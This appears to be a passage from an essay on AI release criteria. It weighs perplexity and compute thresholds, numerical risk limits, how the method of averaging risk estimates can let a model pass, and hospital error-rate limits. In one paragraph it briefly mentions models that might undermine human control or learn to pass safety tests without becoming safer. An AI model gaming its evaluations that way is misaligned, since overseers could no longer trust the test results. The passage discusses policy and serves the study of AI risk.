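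Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in reply and welcomed work on shared measures. He considers perplexity an excellent research tool but objects to using it as a limit because it misses much of what makes models capable, developers could easily game it, and it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is the most worrying for safety, because a criterion that changes how developers build models can make its measurements less informative. A company could stop pretraining just short of the limit and gain the remaining capability through reinforcement learning, which the limit would not cover.

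Like training compute, perplexity is easy to measure but is only an indirect measure of risk. No one has shown which perplexity corresponds to the ability to design a pathogen, let alone to a given probability that somebody will release one, so meeting a perplexity limit does not show that a model meets a risk limit. Perplexity could still serve as a trigger for closer tests, alongside other triggers that respond to reinforcement learning and new tools.

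### Whether to set numerical risk limits now

The best reason to set numerical limits soon is that companies already accept some level of risk whenever they release a model, and without a number, outsiders cannot tell what that level is. Koessler and colleagues argue that a limit fixed in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. A common unit, such as expected deaths, would also show whether a company is spending heavily on a small risk from cyberattacks while neglecting a larger biological one. A risk limit also lets developers look for cheaper or better safeguards.

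The main objection to these criteria is that the risk estimates are too poor. Suppose four assessors put a model's yearly risk of catastrophe at 1 in 10 million, 1 in a million, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. The ordinary average is about 1 in 400, while the geometric mean, which gives less weight to the highest estimate, is about 1 in 56,000. If the limit is 1 in 10,000, the model fails by the first method and passes by the second. Unless the regulator specifies the method, the developer can choose one that lets the model pass.

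A strict limit also gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates, which outsiders can rarely prove wrong. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that auditors have much to verify yet, because companies do not make standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. Methods for measuring whether a model might undermine human control are also unsettled, and training may teach models to do well on the tests without making them safer. Attaching a number to such evidence could make it seem more reliable than it is.

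Others object that a general-purpose technology has too many uses for its developer to be responsible for all of them. Koessler and colleagues reply that a regulator can specify which harms count, for example by including only those that follow directly from a model's use and excluding effects such as unemployment. They think risk limits are especially justified where a single event could cause great harm and no downstream company could be held responsible for it.

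These objections are good reasons not to decide whether a model may be released on a numerical estimate alone, but they give less reason not to set a numerical limit. A regulator could publish a limit on the added risk of a specified catastrophe, require developers to show how their capability thresholds follow from it, and have outside assessors give their own estimates with ranges. If an estimate exceeded the limit, the developer would have to add safeguards, run further tests or justify the release to the regulator. This requirement would be weaker than the rule for aircraft, but the published limit would replace the developer's private judgement of what counts as "low".

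Regulators can set risk criteria for products with a defined use before forecasts of catastrophe improve. For example, a hospital can count dangerous errors in model-generated summaries. About 300,000 summaries without a dangerous error would support the claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that the error rate is below a limit of one in 100,000. When the supplier changes the model, the hospital can keep the limit and test again.
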